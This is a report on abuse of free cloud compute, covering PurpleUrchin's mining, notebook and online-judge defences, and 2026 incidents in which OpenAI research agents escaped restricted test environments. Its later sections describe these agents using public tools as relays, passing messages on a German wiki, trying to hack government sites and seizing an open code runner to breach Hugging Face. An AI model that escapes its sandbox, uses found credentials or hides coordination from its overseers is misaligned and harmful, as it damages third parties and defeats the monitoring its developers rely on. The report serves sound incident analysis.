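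Sign-up checks did not stop the group either. In 2014, about two-thirds of the services that Ragan and Salazar looked at only confirmed an email address, according to Peters. By 2022 many hosts had added further checks, including CAPTCHAs, but the group used software to get past these too. William Gamazo, one of the Unit 42 researchers, told Dark Reading that the group was not "very sophisticated" but had been "very effective". People wrote the software and decided when to run it, whereas in some later cases AI agents opened accounts during tests.

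Other criminals register accounts in bulk to make money from the sign-up itself. In late 2025 Okta, which makes login software, investigated waves of fake registrations that it connected to cybercriminals in Vietnam. When a website texts a code to a new user, a phone company charges for the message, and the fraudsters arrange to receive part of the charge. Closing the fake accounts afterwards does not recover the money, because the website has already paid for the messages.

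### What the hosts could do

Clark told TechTarget that hosts such as GitHub "have to find a balance between too hard and too easy" at sign-up, and that attackers would succeed as long as signing up was not too hard. Clark expected honest users to suffer eventually, when hosts raised their prices or withdrew free service.

Heroku had already decided to withdraw its free plans. In its August announcement, the company said its product, engineering and security teams were spending "an extraordinary amount of effort" on fraud and abuse of those plans. The announcement did not mention PurpleUrchin, which had no public name yet. Other people were surely abusing the plans too, but a group with 100,000 accounts must have caused some of that work. Abuse was probably not the only reason for the withdrawal, because Heroku also wanted to concentrate on businesses that depended on it.

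Heroku acknowledged that many students had put their first application online with its service. It promised a programme for students and nonprofits and credits for selected open-source projects. Everyone else would have to pay at least $7 a month. Ending the free plans for everybody took away the group's free machines at Heroku, which closing accounts had not done.

GitHub, by contrast, still gives each free account a monthly allowance of build time, which GitHub (2025) left unchanged when it announced new prices.

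### Whether the mining was practice for something else

PurpleUrchin put a lot of work into earning very little, and Sysdig's researchers wondered whether it had another purpose. Morin thinks money is the most likely motive but suggests three others.

The group might have been testing its system on obscure coins before moving to valuable ones such as Monero or Bitcoin, which police and security companies watch more closely. Sysdig also mentioned this idea in a statement quoted in Computing's *Novel PURPLEURCHIN attack uses multiple clouds for cryptojacking*. The choice of coins and the jump in new accounts soon afterwards both fit this idea. But the group had been active since 2019 or 2020, which is a long time for a test, and it had automated the sale of its coins, which suggests that it wanted the income. Morin suggests a simpler reason for the choice of coins, that the software for mining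 them was less likely to attract attention.

Morin's second suggestion is an attack on a cryptocurrency itself. Someone who controls more than half of a coin's mining power can manipulate its record of payments, for example by spending the same coins twice. Small coins are more vulnerable because fewer machines mine them, and PurpleUrchin mined small coins. Morin thinks such an attack could be worth millions of dollars, depending on the coin.

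An attacker would need to concentrate on one coin, but PurpleUrchin spread its machines over at least eight. Morin does not estimate the group's share of the mining power behind any of them, and Unit 42, which had far more data, describes no attempt at an attack of this kind. The group could have redirected its machines to a single coin, so the idea is possible, but there is little evidence for it.

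The third possibility is that the mining was a decoy. Morin points to APT32, a hacking group that mined cryptocurrency on its victims' networks in 2020 to draw attention away from its spying there. The comparison is weak because PurpleUrchin had not broken into anyone's network, so it had no spying to hide. Morin acknowledges elsewhere that "there isn't really a compromise here".

Unit 42's Nathaniel Quist told Dark Reading that the group, which wanted the accounts for their processors, could also have used them to scan other organisations' systems for weaknesses, guess passwords or host harmful files. The targets would have seen the attacks coming from cloud companies they trusted. Quist did not claim that PurpleUrchin's operators had tried this. Ragan and Salazar had pointed out the same use for free accounts in 2014.

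## Notebook hosts, demo spaces and online judges: what hosts forbid and watch for

GitHub and Heroku could close the accounts that PurpleUrchin's software had opened, but mybinder.org lets anyone open a notebook without logging in, so its operators have to judge visitors by what their code does. Google Colab asks users to log in and publishes a list of prohibited activities. Online judges usually cut submitted programs off from the internet, which prevents most of the abuse that concerns mybinder.org and Colab.

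### Stopping miners on mybinder.org

Mining is the most common security threat to notebook services that are open to the public, according to 2i2c's *Cryptnono for preventing cryptomining abuse*. 2i2c is a nonprofit that runs part of mybinder.org and notebook services for universities and research groups. Most notebook services can keep miners out by requiring a login, but some stay open for what 2i2c calls "equity and access reasons". A schoolteacher who follows a link from a scientific article, for example, may not belong to any institution that could provide a login.

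Requiring a login does not stop every miner either. GESIS, a German research institute that supports mybinder.org, still had trouble with mining on its own notebook service, which required users to log in.

mybinder.org's operators use cryptnono, an open-source program that watches the code on a host's machines and kills anything it recognises as mining. One of its two mining detectors looks for Monero and follows guidance from the Monero project itself. 2i2c reports that this detector very rarely kills an innocent program, and runs it on all its services by default.

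The other detector compares the full command that started each program with a list of forbidden text, and immediately kills any program that matches. It can kill legitimate programs by mistake. For instance, an economist's analysis of cryptocurrency prices might share some terms with a miner. 2i2c therefore turned it on only where outsiders could get in freely, and planned to use it everywhere once the list had been tested enough.

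When cryptnono kills a program, the user sees only the word "Killed". The operators can look up the reason in their logs, according to 2i2c's guide for engineers. If cryptnono kills an honest user's program by mistake, the user loses some unsaved work and may spend an afternoon looking for a fault in their own code. On mybinder.org, they can then open the link and start again.

Probing other people's computers from a notebook takes little processor time, so a mining detector would miss it. 2i2c has therefore added a tool to cryptnono that detects port scanning and kills the program responsible. Large cloud companies offer their own defences against abuse, but Yuvaraj, who leads 2i2c's technical work, wanted one that would work on any host, including cheaper ones such as Hetzner. The announcement gives no results. 2i2c planned to monitor the tool on mybinder.org and might later use it on its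 other public services.

### What Colab forbids

Colab's terms of May 2024 require users to follow the restrictions in its list of frequently asked questions. In the April 2024 version of that list, Google forbids eight activities to everyone, including paying customers:

- mining cryptocurrency
- cracking passwords
- running denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it fails
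- connecting to remote proxies, which are a kind of relay
- hosting files or running web services that have nothing to do with the notebook
- downloading torrents or sharing files directly with other users' computers
- creating deepfakes
- using several accounts to get around limits

Colab prohibits another four activities only for free users: controlling the machine remotely, working mainly through a web page other than the notebook, training chess programs, and running "workers" for distributed computing projects, which split a huge calculation among many people's computers.

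Google does not say which of these rules came from actual abuse. It could have written several of them as precautions, but the ban on chess training is too specific for that. Chess programs can improve by playing enormous numbers of games against themselves, and volunteer projects ask their supporters to donate computer time for it. Some supporters were probably using Google's computers instead of their own.

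Under the rule about other web pages, Google says, free users often lose their machines when they run web pages for "content generation" on them. Google calls these tools "popular and impressive" but says they need too much computing for a service meant to help people program. Like the chess enthusiasts, these users harm nobody outside Google. All four restrictions on free users concern cost or purpose, so Google lifts them for paying users.

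Paying users must still follow the other eight rules. Several protect people outside Google, such as the owners of the passwords or websites under attack. The rules on proxies and web services suggest that some people wanted Colab for its internet connection as well as its processors. The proxy rule existed by 2022, when TechRadar's *Google is cracking down hard on deepfakes* included it in a summary of Colab's rules.

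That article reported that Google had just added deepfakes to the list. TechRadar suggested that the reason could have been ethical, but also that people making joke videos might have been crowding out researchers. Its summary lists remote control among the things Google did not allow, and mentions no exception for paying customers. By 2024 Google allowed it for those who paid. Programmers routinely work on distant machines by remote control, and intruders use the same tools, so a host can't tell them apart from the connection alone. A customer who pays has at least covered the cost of the machine and left some billing details.

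A host's list of forbidden uses is weaker evidence of past abuse when the host may have copied it from another. The rules for molab, a notebook service run by the software company marimo, repeat several of Colab's phrases almost word for word. marimo's *molab restrictions on use*, updated in June 2026, also forbids reselling computing time and opening the machines to outside traffic. marimo probably started from Google's list and added to it, though it may have met every one of these problems itself.

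Google does not reveal how it detects violations, because "bad actors" try to exploit the free machines. In the April 2026 version of its Colab FAQ, it also declines to publish most usage limits, partly because they change. Google may end a free session without warning for breaking the free-use rules, but says it does not end every such session. A notebook may therefore stop because the user broke a rule, reached an unpublished limit or sat idle for too long.

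### Why online judges cut off the network

Abuse of online judges has a longer written record than abuse of notebook hosts, because contest organisers have studied cheating for decades. Forišek's *Security of Programming Contest Systems* (2006) is an early catalogue of attacks on contest systems. Forišek knew of no earlier list, and tried almost all of the methods on test installations.

Most attacks on online judges aim to win marks. A program might look for the correct answers on the judge's disk, or interfere with the clock that measures its running time. One contestant's program replaced the tool that the judge used to compare answers, so that the judge found no errors, and then removed the replacement. Other programs exhaust the machine's resources. In *Security of Grading Systems*, Mareš (2021) writes that this rarely happens when contestants are all in one room, and then usually by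 mistake, because there is nothing to gain. It is more common in online contests.

Early judges guarded against dangerous programs by checking each request a program made to the operating system, such as a request to open a file. Mareš explains that this worked badly because even simple programs make a surprising variety of requests. The list of safe requests grew long, and it became hard to be sure that everything on it was harmless. The method was also fundamentally insecure for programs that do several things at once, because a request could change after the check but before the system carried it out.

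In 2012, Mareš and Bernard Blackham described Isolate, a sandbox for programming contests with a different design. Isolate lets a program make most kinds of request but tightly limits what it can reach. The program can access only the folders it needs. By default it is also alone on its network, so it can try to open a connection, but there is "nowhere else to connect", according to Mareš and Blackham's manual, *ISOLATE(1)*. Isolate can also limit the program's time, memory and disk space, and it normally allows only one process, so a program cannot start copies of itself.

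Closing the network hardly affects honest contestants. *CSES* (2020) describes a Finnish judge that hosts the country's informatics olympiad. Most of its problems require a program to read prepared input and print an answer, which needs no network connection. Closing the network also makes the contest fairer, because a program cannot fetch a solution from an accomplice or send the secret test data to one. A judge that reports how much time and memory each test took still gives away a little information about the test data, and Forišek writes that some types of contest cannot prevent this.

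A closed network also protects the judge itself. In April 2024 the security company Tanto Security disclosed three critical flaws in Judge0, an open-source judge used in teaching sites, code editors and recruitment platforms. According to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Judge0 Lead to Sandbox Escape, Host Takeover*, the flaws let someone who submitted a program escape the sandbox and take control of the machine, including its database and its access to internal networks.

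Two of the flaws involved how Judge0 handled files in the sandbox. The third depended on a setting that let submitted programs use the network, where they could reach Judge0's own database and use it to escape the sandbox. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-29021* (2024), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's public database, describes this as a weakness of Judge0's default configuration.

Judge0's developers fixed all three flaws in version 1.13.1. Over 300 copies of Judge0 were running on machines owned by organisations and individuals, who may have had to install the fix themselves. Self-hosted copies can't all be repaired at once by a host's staff, as a central service can, so the safety of each copy depends on its owner's settings and how promptly the owner updates it.

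Notebook hosts cannot copy the judges' solution, because a typical Colab notebook begins by installing software libraries and downloading data. They also cannot list the permitted sites in advance, because researchers keep their data on thousands of servers. mybinder.org compromises by blocking some kinds of connection, so the physicists in Chicago had to change how their notebook fetched its data.

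Demo spaces have a second reason to stay connected, because they serve outside visitors. Many also call an AI model that runs on another company's machines. Hugging Face permits ordinary web requests for such uses. In one later case, a research agent used a demo space as a relay.

### What the other defences cost honest users

**Identity checks** shut some people out, as GitLab's card check did, but Colab also uses them to give some users more. Students and staff at universities in the United States can get a free year of its paid plan if an outside company, SheerID, confirms their status, which sometimes requires documents. A student in Kenya gets only the free version. The offer also has a limited number of places.

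**Quotas and time limits** apply to everyone, whether or not the host suspects abuse. They limit what a single session can cost the host, which matters most for mining. Google ends free Colab sessions after 12 hours at most, so a student training a model overnight has to save the results regularly or risk losing them. The International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students, began limiting compilation time after one program took about 90 seconds to compile. Forišek reports that the program was legitimate.

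A relay or a port scan needs very little processor time, so a quota designed for miners may never affect it. To catch these uses, a host has to watch traffic, including how many other machines a program contacts and whether the connections fit the service's purpose. In doing so, the host also learns something about what its users read and download. A researcher who collects thousands of web pages for a study may look suspicious, because many scrapers and scanners also contact large numbers of sites.

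Heavy use is an equally uncertain sign of abuse. mybinder.org's operators once found that a large fraction of their traffic came from a few projects belonging to Petlja, a Serbian organisation that teaches programming. People had opened more than 100,000 sessions in three weeks, and at busy times up to 95% of attempts to open one of the projects' notebooks failed. An operator wrote to ask what Petlja was doing and suggested that a dedicated service might suit it better. An automatic rule against the heaviest users might have cut off a class during a lesson.

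**Reports from victims** can reveal abuse that the host has missed. A company that sees attempts to break into its systems can look up who owns the address they came from and complain to that owner. By then the damage may already be done, and the host still has to find out which user was responsible. It can use its records to trace the activity to an account on Colab, but only to a session and the notebook it opened on mybinder.org.

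**Account closure** did little to stop PurpleUrchin, but it can be harsh on an honest user. marimo's rules allow it to ban an account without notice. Ending a single session, as Google and mybinder.org do, is milder and easier to undo after a mistake. It also suits automatic detection better, because software that acts within seconds leaves no time for human review.

### Secrecy and false alarms

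Contest organisers favour openness about security, while notebook hosts favour secrecy. Forišek argues that a judge's design should be public and that obscurity has never worked as a defence. Mareš agrees, and published several attacks that organisers had discussed only among themselves, so that more contests could protect against them. Google will not discuss its detection system, and 2i2c encrypts both cryptnono's list of forbidden text and the method for producing it.

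Both positions make sense because the defences work differently. A program inside Isolate has no network access even if its author has read the whole manual. The list in cryptnono describes what miners' programs currently look like, so miners who knew its contents could change their programs to evade it. 2i2c keeps as little secret as it can. It publishes cryptnono's code, and it will give the list to any customer who leaves to run their service themselves, because it promises customers that they can do so.

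Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check how well the detection works. 2i2c describes one detector's false alarm rate as very low and says the other's may be above zero, but gives no figure for either. Google doesn't say how accurate Colab's detection is. Li and colleagues published exact figures for their defence on build servers, but they measured how much it delayed ordinary jobs, not how often a detector would wrongly stop them.

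Even a small error rate matters when most users are honest. Suppose, for illustration, that a notebook host runs 50,000 sessions a week and 500 of them are mining. A detector that catches 90% of miners and wrongly stops 1% of everyone else would end 450 mining sessions and 495 honest ones. More than half of the sessions it stopped would be honest, even though it classified about 99% of all sessions correctly. Such errors are a reason to test a detector before using it everywhere, as 2i2c does.

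A host can reduce the harm by choosing a gentler response when it is less certain. It might kill a program that closely matches a known miner, but have a person review a session that only has unusual traffic. These reviews take staff time, which a host that runs on donations may not have.

### Rules for AI agents in 2026

Google's main changes to Colab for AI agents in 2026 encouraged their use. On 17 March it released software that lets any compatible agent control a Colab notebook. The agent can create a notebook, install libraries, and write and run code, and its user can watch or take over at any point (Mew, 2026, *Announcing the Colab MCP Server*). MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools.

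Mew's reasons include safety. Letting an autonomous agent run code on one's own computer "may not be ideal", and Colab offers a separate machine for it. If the agent deletes the wrong files, it deletes them from a temporary machine at Google. But the agent's requests to websites also come from Google's address. Mew does not discuss abuse in the announcement or say whether Google watches agents differently from people.

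In June Google followed this with a command-line tool that works without a notebook page. A person or an agent can use it to obtain a machine with a graphics card, run a program there and fetch the results, according to Help Net Security's *Google Colab CLI opens runtimes to Claude Code and Codex*. Google's example is an agent that trains a small language model to write database queries.

Both tools make some of Colab's older signals harder to interpret. In April 2026, a month after the first release, Google still promised priority to people "actively programming in a notebook", without explaining whether an agent counts. An agent can write and run code all night with nobody at the keyboard, so steady activity is no longer good evidence that a person is working. Google's own software now also allows control from outside the notebook page, which Google had restricted for free users. Google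 can presumably recognise connections made through its own tools, but it cannot tell from the connection alone what an agent is trying to do.

The newest defence at mybinder.org is the tool against port scanning. Yuvaraj describes it as part of being a responsible host and does not mention AI agents. The tool reacts to the program's behaviour, so it should work the same way whether a person or an agent starts the scan. It would not react to an agent that makes a few ordinary web requests to a single site.

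If an online judge has no network access, it makes little difference whether a person or an agent wrote the program. The code can use up its allotted time and memory, and then it stops. An owner who allows outside connections has to watch traffic just as a notebook host does.

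## Research agents that used public web tools as relays, 2025 and 2026

In 2026, AI agents looking up facts on the web used a demo space, a page scanner and a web archive as relays, and tried to use other public tools the same way. Many of these agents belonged to OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had given them web access from the start, unlike the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July.

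The agents were working on ordinary research questions. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, a collusion.wiki study by Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective and three others, reconstructs some of the tasks from messages that agents left online. A task usually had five questions. In one example, the agent believed it had almost 16 minutes for the first question, then a break of about 43 minutes when it could search the web without knowing what came next. Von Arx and the others could not tell whether the tasks were part of training or a test. The agents were supposed to be able to read the web but not write to it.

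Requesting a web page also sends information to the site, so an agent allowed only to read web pages can still cause other people's machines to act. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) treats this as a risk to ChatGPT's users, whose private details could leak to a website. The programmer Simon Willison thinks OpenAI's restrictions on the research agents rested on the "quite naïve" assumption that requesting a page never changes anything.

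### The demo-space relay of 26 May

The clearest case is in OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion, which also describes what some other agents did earlier, on 26 May. These agents could reach the web through a gateway that OpenAI controlled. They found six access tokens belonging to Hugging Face users. The tokens, which are strings of characters that programs present instead of passwords, had been left where anyone could find them. The agents used them to create a project on Hugging Face, and one agent then set up a small web relay in a demo space.

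Agents had used an exposed token before. On 13 May, one could not find a protein database file it needed by searching the web. It guessed that the exercise came from Hugging Face and used somebody's token to look for the file there. That agent only searched, whereas the agents of 26 May published something of their own and left it running on Hugging Face's machines.

Hugging Face's limits on outgoing connections do not stop a relay that needs only ordinary web requests, and requests sent to a website through this one would have carried no sign of OpenAI. The sign-up checks that hosts built against miners would not have helped either, because the agents did not open accounts. They used tokens that real users had left exposed. Closing those users' accounts would have punished the wrong people, but Hugging Face could cancel a token without affecting the rest of the account.

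Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and found cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not say whether the team knew about the relay. The public learned of the relay three months later, and OpenAI now accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It says the relay arose in an unrelated research project and that it has no evidence of a connection to the July intrusion. OpenAI itself identified the agents as its own.

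### Page scans on urlquery

urlquery.net is a security service that opens suspicious links on its own machines and reports what the pages do. Many of the reports are public, so researchers could go back through them.

In September 2026, Transluce, a research organisation that studies the behaviour of AI models, published *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026). It identified about 30,000 scans on the link-checking site between November 2025 and September 2026 that may have come from agents. The researchers could not see who had requested a scan, so they judged by what it was for. Someone worried about a link normally checks it once, but whoever requested these scans was looking for particular, often obscure, statistics and changed approach when an attempt failed.

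The first complex case dates from 6 March, when an agent was apparently looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics. It requested the data directly, then tried a service that turns web pages into plain text, and finally got urlquery's browser to run a program the agent had written. From mid-April, thousands of scans used the same method. Cable and colleagues are confident that agents were using urlquery by March. They have weaker evidence for November 2025, when bursts of simpler scans requested historical data on theme parks and figures from the Thai government. Those scans shared some targets with the later ones, but different agents may have made them.

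More than half of the 30,000 scans may have targeted a statistics site run by UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development. *OpenAI agents tried to bruteforce a UN website's API fields* (Rowan H-J, 2026) uses Transluce's data to study over 16,500 scans of the site. The agents guessed at the site's settings until they found the data, and over time they learned to extract more with each scan. They also disguised some of their requests to get past a filter that did not exist. The scans ran from 13 April to 19 June, just over two months, although *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times* (Hale, 2026) gives the period as three months.

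Three times, agents went beyond awkward ways of reading public data and tried to hack the organisation that published it. They targeted the University of New Mexico's digital library on 25 and 26 May, and Data USA, a site that presents American public statistics, on 28 May. On 20 and 21 June they targeted the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency. The agents' tasks were unrelated to hacking, but they tried it after failing to get the data in normal ways.

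Cable and colleagues found only a few hacking attempts in each case and no sign that any succeeded. They could not rule out success, because urlquery also allows private scans and the agents may have used other tools. Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) separately reviewed the public evidence for 48 hours and concluded in *Rogue Agents Investigation* that agents had got into some staging environments, which are test versions of websites. The reviewers could not rule out access to sensitive data, because the records left by some of the agents' methods had been erased or were out of reach.

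The scans grew more sophisticated, so the agents may have learned the habit in training. Cable and colleagues say the evidence is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. OpenAI's own review supports the general idea. In one training run for the model mainly responsible for the July intrusion, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for tools they were not supposed to use, and OpenAI's training system sometimes rewarded them for it because they had completed the task. However, that model may not have run the urlquery scans.

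### A web archive and 200,000 requests

A week after the urlquery study, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* that agents had used a second service, Arquivo.pt, in much the same way. This Portuguese web archive saves a copy of a page when a visitor asks. On 17 June, agents made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website, an average of over two a second. One group of requests included a crude hacking attempt, which failed.

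The agents seem to have been working on a question from DeepSearchQA, a set of test questions published by Google. The question was which of four south-eastern states had the most school counsellors per student reported as a victim of race-related harassment in 2017–2018. A person could answer it with a few searches of the department's site. Sending another thousand requests took an agent little effort, and the archive's and the department's servers handled them.

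Transluce told the department about the hacking attempt on 25 September, a hundred days after it happened. A spokesperson said the department had seen no effect on its services. Cable and colleagues found no instance of agents obtaining non-public information in this or the other government cases they examined.

Arquivo.pt also recorded 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada, a federal agency, on 28 May and 9 June. The agents were looking for records of Canadian divorces between 1905 and 1911. Thirteen of the requests were attempts to find or exploit a weakness. The pattern resembles the other cases, but Cable and colleagues do not confidently attribute the requests to OpenAI.

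### What Wikimedia found on its own sites

The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, searched its own records after reading about agents on other sites, and published the results on 5 October. It had found unauthorised edits, attempts to break into a note-taking tool and a great deal of automated traffic (Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*).

Almost all the edits were tests on sandbox pages, where newcomers to Wikipedia practise and general readers do not look. A few more serious edits changed the settings of a tool that helps editors write citations. Wikimedia believes the agents did this to use the tool as a relay for fetching data from other sites. Wikipedia allows automated editing if the operator discloses it and the volunteer editors approve, but nobody had asked for approval.

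The note-taking tool, Etherpad, lets several people type in the same document. Some agents tried to break into it or make it fetch pages for them, but failed. Others used it as intended, to keep notes on their tasks. Wikimedia found no sign that these notes led to coordination between agents.

Of the Wikimedia services involved, the Wikidata Query Service comes closest to shared public compute. A researcher who wants a list of every bridge in Portugal built before 1900 can write the question as a short piece of code, which Wikimedia's servers run on Wikidata, a free database of facts. Agents sent the service hundreds of thousands of queries. They also made millions of other automated requests and crawled millions of pages, mainly on Wikidata and Wikimedia's library of images and other media.

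The query service suffered a partial outage in May. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) reports from Wikimedia's incident record that half of the queries from outside timed out and six servers gave answers based on data more than 20 hours old. Wikimedia says only that the agents' traffic "may have contributed". Many other automated programs use its sites, and in 2025 it reported that they had increased its bandwidth use by 50% since 2024. Without a breakdown of that day's traffic, nobody can say how much of the outage the agents caused.

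Wikimedia made its announcement almost five months after the outage. Its staff had dealt with the outage at the time without publicly connecting it to AI agents. Wikimedia published a list of the edits, which others can check. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Foundation Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes it as saying only that it "believes" OpenAI operated the agents. Wikimedia found no evidence that the agents had compromised its systems or data, but complained about the effort that investigation and attribution had taken. It asked AI companies to make their agents easy for website owners to identify, so that owners can choose how to deal with them.

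### Messages on a German wiki

In the best-known of these cases, agents used public wikis for storage and messaging rather than computing. They left about 18,000 posts, most of them on DSE wiki, a German-language site that had received only 20 edits in the previous decade. They shared answers to their questions and ways around OpenAI's restrictions. When an administrator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ".

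The first successful post dates from 24 May. A human moderator noticed the activity on 2 June, according to Willison, two weeks before it suddenly grew. The wiki's access logs suggest that OpenAI's monitoring caught the activity, although The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* claims that it did not. Internet addresses related to OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June, and the agents abruptly stopped posting the next day. Von Arx and the others conclude that OpenAI had found out. The company said nothing publicly until they published their study on 4 September, more than three months after the first post. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) criticised the company for keeping quiet.

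### Attributing anonymous traffic

OpenAI has since confirmed that the agents on the wiki were its own, as eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports. Several other attributions depend on that confirmation. Because a relay hides the sender, investigators had to look for signs that the same agents were active on the wiki and elsewhere.

The investigators started with network addresses. On DSE wiki, 98.5% of the suspected edits came from Microsoft's Azure. That alone proves little, because anyone can rent a machine there. They also found traffic from the service that fetches web pages for ChatGPT, which points more directly to OpenAI.

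Many agents also labelled themselves. Some used account names such as "OpenAIResearcher" on the wiki, and more than 10,000 of the requests to the Department of Education carried a tag beginning with "oai". These labels are weak evidence by themselves because anyone can fake them, but a hoaxer would have had to do so for weeks, across thousands of requests for dull statistics.

Overlaps between services are harder to fake. On 6 June, urlquery received two scans of UNCTAD's figures on trade in plastics. Forty minutes after the second scan, an agent created a page on another wiki listing the exact addresses the scans had used. Agents had used 54 Azure addresses to create that page and to make other edits and searches about UNCTAD. Edits on DSE wiki had also come from 45 of these addresses. Rowan H-J therefore considers it "highly likely" that OpenAI's agents were responsible for the scans. Cable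 and colleagues add that the complex scans on urlquery collapsed on the same day as the activity on the wiki.

The same reasoning links two of the three hacking attempts, those on Data USA and the Australian institute, to the agents that OpenAI has confirmed. The attempt on the University of New Mexico has no such direct link. A shared target would not establish one, because another developer's agents would visit the same websites if they were given the same public test questions.

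Volunteers did much of this work. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes them searching for more sites in the days after the wiki study appeared. The Reuters journalists Satter and Seetharaman reported that six separate groups of investigators had found more than ten by 9 September. They wrote that the behaviour "falls short of hacking" and was in some ways closer to spam, but this was two weeks before Transluce published the hacking attempts. The volunteers could see only what the agents had left in public. OpenAI also has the agents' instructions and written reasoning, which could settle most of the remaining questions about who did what and why.

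### OpenAI's response

In early September, OpenAI said it was reviewing its agents' activity more broadly and had found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face intrusion. It also said it was working on a framework for reporting cases in which its models misbehave.

By then OpenAI already knew about a case more serious than the wiki messages. On 18 June, one of its agents had reached files on a statistics site for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI discovered this in mid-August, while reviewing old records after the July intrusion. It told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to a public inbox. That was 84 days after the event, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating first. On 29 September it apologised and admitted that it should have told the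 government sooner, according to Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*.

The seriousness of the Medicare case is disputed. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the agent had found a way around repeated refusals and reached non-public files. But Martin (2026) found, in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, that archived copies of the site suggest its own code sent visitors to an address that required no login. If so, the agent may simply have followed the site's directions. Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's logs when Martin wrote, so outsiders could not check either account.

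OpenAI did not answer The Record's questions about Wikimedia's findings. On the day Wikimedia published them, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Politico that people should put up with "some bad things happening" in return for what AI offers. OpenAI's review of past activity covers 50 petabytes of records and costs more than $500,000 a day, according to the company's figures in Bot Mutiny. If the review is thorough, it may find cases that left no public trace.

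OpenAI had also sharply reduced its research agents' access to the web gateway on 20 July, as part of its response to the Hugging Face intrusion. Yet Transluce found similar scans on urlquery as late as 16 September. Some of OpenAI's agents may still have been able to reach the service, or another developer's agents may have started using it too.

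## An open code-testing service as the base for the Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing used a code-testing application as a base for breaking into Hugging Face. The application ran on the machines of Modal, a cloud company that runs code for software developers. One of Modal's customers had put it online without a login, so anyone on the internet could send it code to run.

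The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each of its 898 tasks requires an agent to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards that its customers' models have, to measure everything the models could do. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. Less of it came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells.

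OpenAI ran the test in a restricted environment. The agents could install software from an internal package store, but they were not supposed to contact the internet or one another. On 8 July some of them got out through a previously unknown flaw in the store's software.

### The warnings of 27 June and 4 to 5 July

On 27 June a monitoring tool had reported that something was probing machines inside OpenAI's research network. Staff traced the probing to an ExploitGym test and saw that the agents were using the package store to exchange messages and reach other machines. The staff on call still advised that the test did not have to stop.

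Agents had gained administrator control of the store the day before. They used it so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. An alert the next day led to a second investigation, which found an unauthorised user and other signs of a takeover. OpenAI took the store offline, cancelled the agents' passwords, built a replacement and reported the flaw to the software's maker. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC, agents reached an outside website.

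OpenAI had repaired the flaw and locked the intruders out, as a company normally would. But these intruders were its own agents, and the resumed tests started many more of them. Some ran on the research model, which OpenAI had trained during the weeks when agents could use the store for messages and internet access. They soon found a new way to leave each other messages in the rebuilt store.

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not realise at the time that the agents had a message board, or why it mattered. The staff who investigated on 27 June had seen the board, so part of the failure was that this information did not reach the leaders. OpenAI says its new software monitoring of the agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though the alert of 27 June had come two weeks before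 the breach.

### The open application

The application was a copy of CyberGym, an earlier hacking test by the University of California, Berkeley researchers who developed ExploitGym. Like an online judge, it ran submitted code and returned a result. A well-designed judge blocks submitted code from accessing the network, but this application could contact the rest of the internet.

The agents badly needed such a machine. Their way out of OpenAI's environment seems only to have let them fetch web pages, according to Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an independent study of the public evidence that appeared in September. From the application they could run programs of their own and send data wherever they liked. Hugging Face called it the "control, staging, and egress base for the entire campaign", in a passage that Schneier (2026), in *More on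 the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes at length. (Egress means outgoing traffic.)

The application relayed the agents' requests to other companies' services, and some requests used passwords or tokens that the agents had found in public. It also sent results back through other websites and published files on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that agents built and maintained shared tools for reaching the internet through the application, so they didn't each have to work out how to use it. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

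Published times for the takeover differ. OpenAI records that agents first ran code on the application at 08:30 on 9 July. By 11:34 they could run commands there with administrator rights, but only one per submission. Two agents had opened a continuous command session by 20:16. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by an Italian technology company, gives 04:01 as the time when commands began running with administrator rights. The earlier time is probably more accurate, because Hugging Face worked from logs left on the application itself, while OpenAI lists the first cases it could confirm.

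Accounts also differ on whether the agents broke into the application or simply used it. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, said the customer had set up an interface that let anyone run code and the agent had used it. OpenAI says the application required no login, but that its model exploited it to gain full control of the customer's container. Both descriptions can be true, since anyone could send code to the application, but taking control of the whole container went well beyond testing a program.

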